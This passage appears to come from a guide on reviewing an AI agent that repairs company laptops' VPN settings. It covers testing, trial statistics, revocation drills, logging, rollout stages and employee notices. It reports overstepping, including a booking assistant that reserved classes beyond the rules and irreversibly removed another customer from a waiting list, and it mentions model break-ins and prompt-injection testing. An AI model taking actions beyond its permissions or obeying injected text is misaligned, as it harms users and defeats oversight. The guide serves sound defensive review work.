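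To check for ordinary mistakes, testers break laptops in known ways and let the agent repair them. Some laptops should have the wrong address, while others should have faults outside the catalogue, such as an expired certificate or an outage at the company's own server. For faults outside the catalogue, the agent should change nothing and open a ticket. Other cases should include an easy but wrong solution. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an assistant that was meant to book a gym class in Australia. It reserved classes further ahead than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it couldn't reverse. The user got the booking, so the assistant would have passed a test that checked only whether the task succeeded. Testers should therefore compare full copies of the laptop's settings from before and after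 each repair, and ignore the agent's own account of what it did.

The review should include a drill in revoking the agent's access. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations in August to retain the ability to shut agents down immediately, according to MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026). The company tests this ability by having someone withdraw the agent's access in the middle of a repair, without warning the team, and measuring how long the agent's tool calls keep working. That person shouldn't be the owner, who may be on holiday when a real shutdown is needed.

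The reviewer has to begin by finding every credential the agent can use. A company can revoke some of these only through their issuers. Some users of the coding service OpenCode faced this problem in October, when the service told them it had exposed their access keys for other companies' models. The case appears in Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an Arabic summary of an article sponsored by the identity-security company BeyondTrust.

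A laptop with a broken connection may never receive the order to stop the VPN assistant, so the repair service has to enforce the ten-minute limit by the laptop's own clock. The drill should include a laptop that loses its network halfway through, and should end by checking that the employee still has working settings and that version 1 still answers her questions.

### What 300 clean trials prove

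Suppose the agent repairs 300 test laptops without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a result is

(1 − p)^300.

An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 0.99^300 ≈ 4.9% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure, and a worse agent has a smaller chance. If the agent passes all 300, the company can therefore rule out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. For other numbers of trials without a failure, dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates this upper bound. The probability that this particular agent's failure rate is below 1% also depends on how good such agents usually are, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

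An upper bound of 1% leaves room for a lot of damage at 10,000 repairs a year:

| True failure rate | Expected failures a year | Chance of passing 300 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100 | 5% |
| 1 in 200 | 50 | 22% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5 | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 97% |

The test hardly distinguishes an agent that damages five laptops a year from one that damages a single laptop. Ruling out a rate above one in 2,000 would take about 6,000 clean trials, and ruling out one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. Even those numbers are small for rare and serious behaviour. According to Lebanon24's summary, one AI laboratory disclosed six incidents in 141,006 evaluations, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, 300 trials would have only a 1.3% chance of including at least one incident. Laboratory evaluations are very different from VPN repairs, but the comparison shows how little a few hundred tests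 can reveal about rare, serious failures.

A company can also end up with a weaker bound than 1% without noticing. If the 300 trials are 30 different faults repeated ten times each, and the agent always handles the same fault the same way, the company has effectively run only 30 trials and the bound is about 10%. Rerunning the test until the agent passes is worse, because an agent that fails once in 200 repairs has a 22% chance of passing a single round but a 72% chance of passing at least one round out of five. If the vendor fixes the cause of a failure, the testers need 300 new cases. Testers also shouldn't dismiss a single failure in 300 as a fluke, since it raises the bound to about 1.6%.

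The formula doesn't apply to the injection tests. Attackers choose their attempts and learn from them, so the attempts are neither independent nor a random sample of future attacks. A clean result means that two capable people failed to find a successful attack within a week, which is useful to know but can't be converted into a rate. Even if the success rate per hostile page were below 1%, 200 such pages a year could still make at least one successful attack likely.

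The better response to these limits is to reduce the harm a failure can cause. The repair service has only four actions, so testers can try them all, alone and in pairs. The statistics then need to cover only the model's choice among the four, where the worst outcome is an interrupted call or a laptop that stays broken until a technician looks at it.

### The release decision

The decision should allow for more answers than yes, for instance a release with fewer permissions, a postponement or a refusal. If it is yes, the company can widen access in stages. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend increasing access and autonomy step by step and taking both back after failures. Companies often plan such stages in weeks and start with a small group, but at two repairs per employee a year a small group teaches them almost nothing:

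| Stage | What the agent does | Repairs a month | Time to reach 300 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions, all 5,000 employees | Proposes a repair, which a technician checks and carries out | 833 | 11 days |
| Pilot with 50 employees | Carries out approved repairs | 8 | 3 years |
| Pilot with 1,000 employees | Carries out approved repairs | 167 | 8 weeks |
| General release | Carries out approved repairs | 833 | 11 days |

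Fifty people are enough to test whether the approval message is confusing. To measure mistakes, the company should first have the agent only suggest repairs, then move to the larger pilot. Technicians would spend about 100 hours on 300 suggested repairs at 20 minutes each, though they would have handled some of those faults anyway. The company should choose the 1,000 people for the larger pilot at random, because volunteers for a new IT tool tend to be people who would notice a bad repair. It should also write down what would stop a stage, which could be one change outside the permission table or two laptops that a technician has to restore.

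**Logs.** For every repair, the harness records who asked, what they approved, which tool calls the model made and what each call changed. It should also record the calls it refused. A joint October 16 guide from the US agencies NIST, CISA and the NSA recommends logging refused actions, according to Lebanon24's summary. If the VPN assistant tries to call a firewall tool that doesn't exist, no harm has been done yet, but some text it read probably prompted the call, and it may read the same text on the next laptop.

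The agent must not be able to edit these records. The six agencies advise isolating agents so that they have no write access to logs, and having a person review any request to delete a log before it is carried out. Records of tool calls are small and worth keeping for at least a year, because companies often learn late that they should check them, as Anthropic did before it found its models' three break-ins. The VPN logs contain personal data, so the company deletes them after 30 days, as the permission table requires.

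**Rollback.** The company needs a way to undo a single repair and a way to retire the agent altogether. The service undoes a repair by restoring the saved settings, and technicians should test this on a few laptops without a network connection. The company can retire the agent and go back to the chatbot only if version 1 still works, so it should know before release if the vendor plans to discontinue version 1.

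**Notice to existing users.** Employees who clicked "I agree" two years ago agreed to a program that answers questions. The company shouldn't treat that click as permission to change their laptops. It can leave repairs switched off for each employee until she has seen a new notice, such as:

> The helpdesk can now repair your VPN as well as explain how to fix it. With your permission, it will read your VPN settings and part of the VPN log, which includes the names of networks you have used. It can restore the standard server address and restart the VPN, which may interrupt a call. It can't see your screen or open your documents. It will ask you on your phone before it changes anything. If you say no, you will get written instructions as before.

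The last sentence matters because an employee can't refuse freely if refusing cuts her off from the helpdesk. Even so, she may feel pressure to accept what her employer proposes, so the company's lawyers may prefer a legal basis other than consent for processing her data. She should get the notice either way. Someone also has to check the notice against the permission table at each release, or it will become as inaccurate as AMP Futures' consent message.

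**Acceptance of the remaining risk.** Finally, a person with authority over the whole IT budget, or over the business that depends on it, signs a statement accepting the risks that the tests couldn't rule out. The statement should be specific, because a signature under "residual risks are acceptable" means little. It should state that the agent may choose the wrong repair in up to 1% of cases, or 100 times a year; that a technician can restore each laptop within the day; that the vendor receives parts of the VPN log; and that the acceptance expires on June 30. If the person objects to the error rate, the review has worked, and the owner can remove a permission or run more trials.

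### The next review, and how big it should be

In the agencies' purchasing scenario, a company evaluates permissions only at initial deployment. Other agents gradually come to rely on the purchasing agent, and nobody asks whether its access still makes sense. Sotiropoulos likewise warns against treating assurance as "one and done".

The VPN assistant should get a new review when its acceptance expires, when any row of the permission table changes, when the vendor replaces the model, or after a failure that harmed someone. The company can automate part of this with a nightly script that compares the harness's tools and accounts with the approved table and switches repairs off if it finds any that aren't listed. This prevents a vendor who adds a tool on a Friday evening from using it on 5,000 laptops over the weekend.

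Most of these reviews should be short. The agencies suggest classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and NIST wants organisations to apply its identity principles according to risk. For the helpdesk, that could work out as follows:

| Change | What to redo | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| A new help article about a known fault | Normal editing, with a check for commands and addresses | The editor |
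| A new model with the same tools | All four kinds of test with new cases, then the suggestion stage | The owner |
| A new repair without free text | Differences, one row of the table, tests of the repair and its undo, a pilot | The owner and a security specialist |
| Read access to another log | Differences, threat model, injection tests, notice to employees | The owner and whoever handles data protection |
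| Fewer approval prompts, or many more users | Threat model, tests of mistakes, acceptance of risk | Whoever signed for the risk |
| Screen access, general file access or a shell | Everything | Whoever signed for the risk |

When a change fits two rows, the larger review applies. The company should also consider small changes together, since ten new repairs in a year can turn a narrow agent into a broad one.

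A full review takes about as much work at a small firm as at a large one, but it saves a large firm far more time. If the review takes 150 hours and the firm has 10,000 faults a year, a catalogue that fixes 70% of them saves technicians about 2,300 hours a year and makes up for the time spent on the review in less than four weeks. A firm with 50 employees and 100 faults a year saves about 23 hours a year, so it would need more than six years. Such a firm can still write the permission table in an afternoon and try the undo button on one laptop. For the tests, it has to rely on the vendor or a trusted outside tester, and if neither has tests to show, it should probably stay with the chatbot.

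### What the official advice leaves open

The six agencies and OWASP agree on most of what a company should do. They recommend narrow privileges, a separate identity for each agent, human approval for actions with serious consequences, good logs and repeated attacks by testers. The NCSC's interim advice of August adds a useful first step. Heaton (2026) writes in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own* that a company should first decide how much autonomy the agent needs, and shouldn't rely on the model's built-in safety features.

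This agreement counts for less than it seems to, because the sources draw on one another. The agencies refer readers to OWASP's work for threat modelling. Sotiropoulos names NIST and the NCSC among the bodies that OWASP consulted, and the NCSC is one of the six agencies.

The agencies are stricter about which tasks to choose. They advise organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and to begin with clearly defined ones. Diagnosing a VPN fault nearly qualifies, except that the log contains personal data, and the company could release that row of the table first. Restoring an approved address is easy to reverse and probably qualifies. Giving the agent an administrator's shell on the same laptop doesn't, even though a vendor's data sheet would list both as "VPN repair".

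Some of their other recommendations would be excessive here, such as having several agents vote on an action or making an agent prove cryptographically that it runs unmodified code. They wrote for governments and critical infrastructure as well as for industry. Yet they don't say how many trials to run or what result counts as a pass, and they don't discuss how to inform people who accepted a chatbot and now have an agent. They recommend two pages of tests but also concede that gaps in current evaluation methods make it "nearly impossible" to validate an agent's security reliably. They sensibly conclude that organisations should put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

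Neither the agencies nor OWASP's announcements offer data showing that organisations that do such reviews suffer less harm. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) says that more than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to its list, which is evidence of what experts worry about. Sotiropoulos and colleagues say the ten risks are not theoretical, but name an example for only six. The ServiceNow flaw, published a month later, would be an example of one of the other four.

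Surveys don't settle the matter either. In one by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 65% of enterprises reported at least one incident involving an agent, according to IT Brew. The figure doesn't separate companies that had reviewed their agents from those that hadn't. Even a breakdown could mislead, because a company that reviews its agents carefully will also notice more incidents. DIGIT reports that the NCSC expects effective practices to change as the evidence develops.

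The parts of a review deserve different amounts of confidence. Removing a permission works mechanically, since an agent without a shell can't run a command. A revocation drill shows whether the company can cut off the agent's access. A named owner, a notice or a signature helps only if people behave differently because of it, which is much harder to observe. The company can at least count what each review changed, such as permissions removed, failures found and releases postponed. Five full reviews in a row that change nothing could mean that the upgrades have become very good or that nobody is reading the forms.
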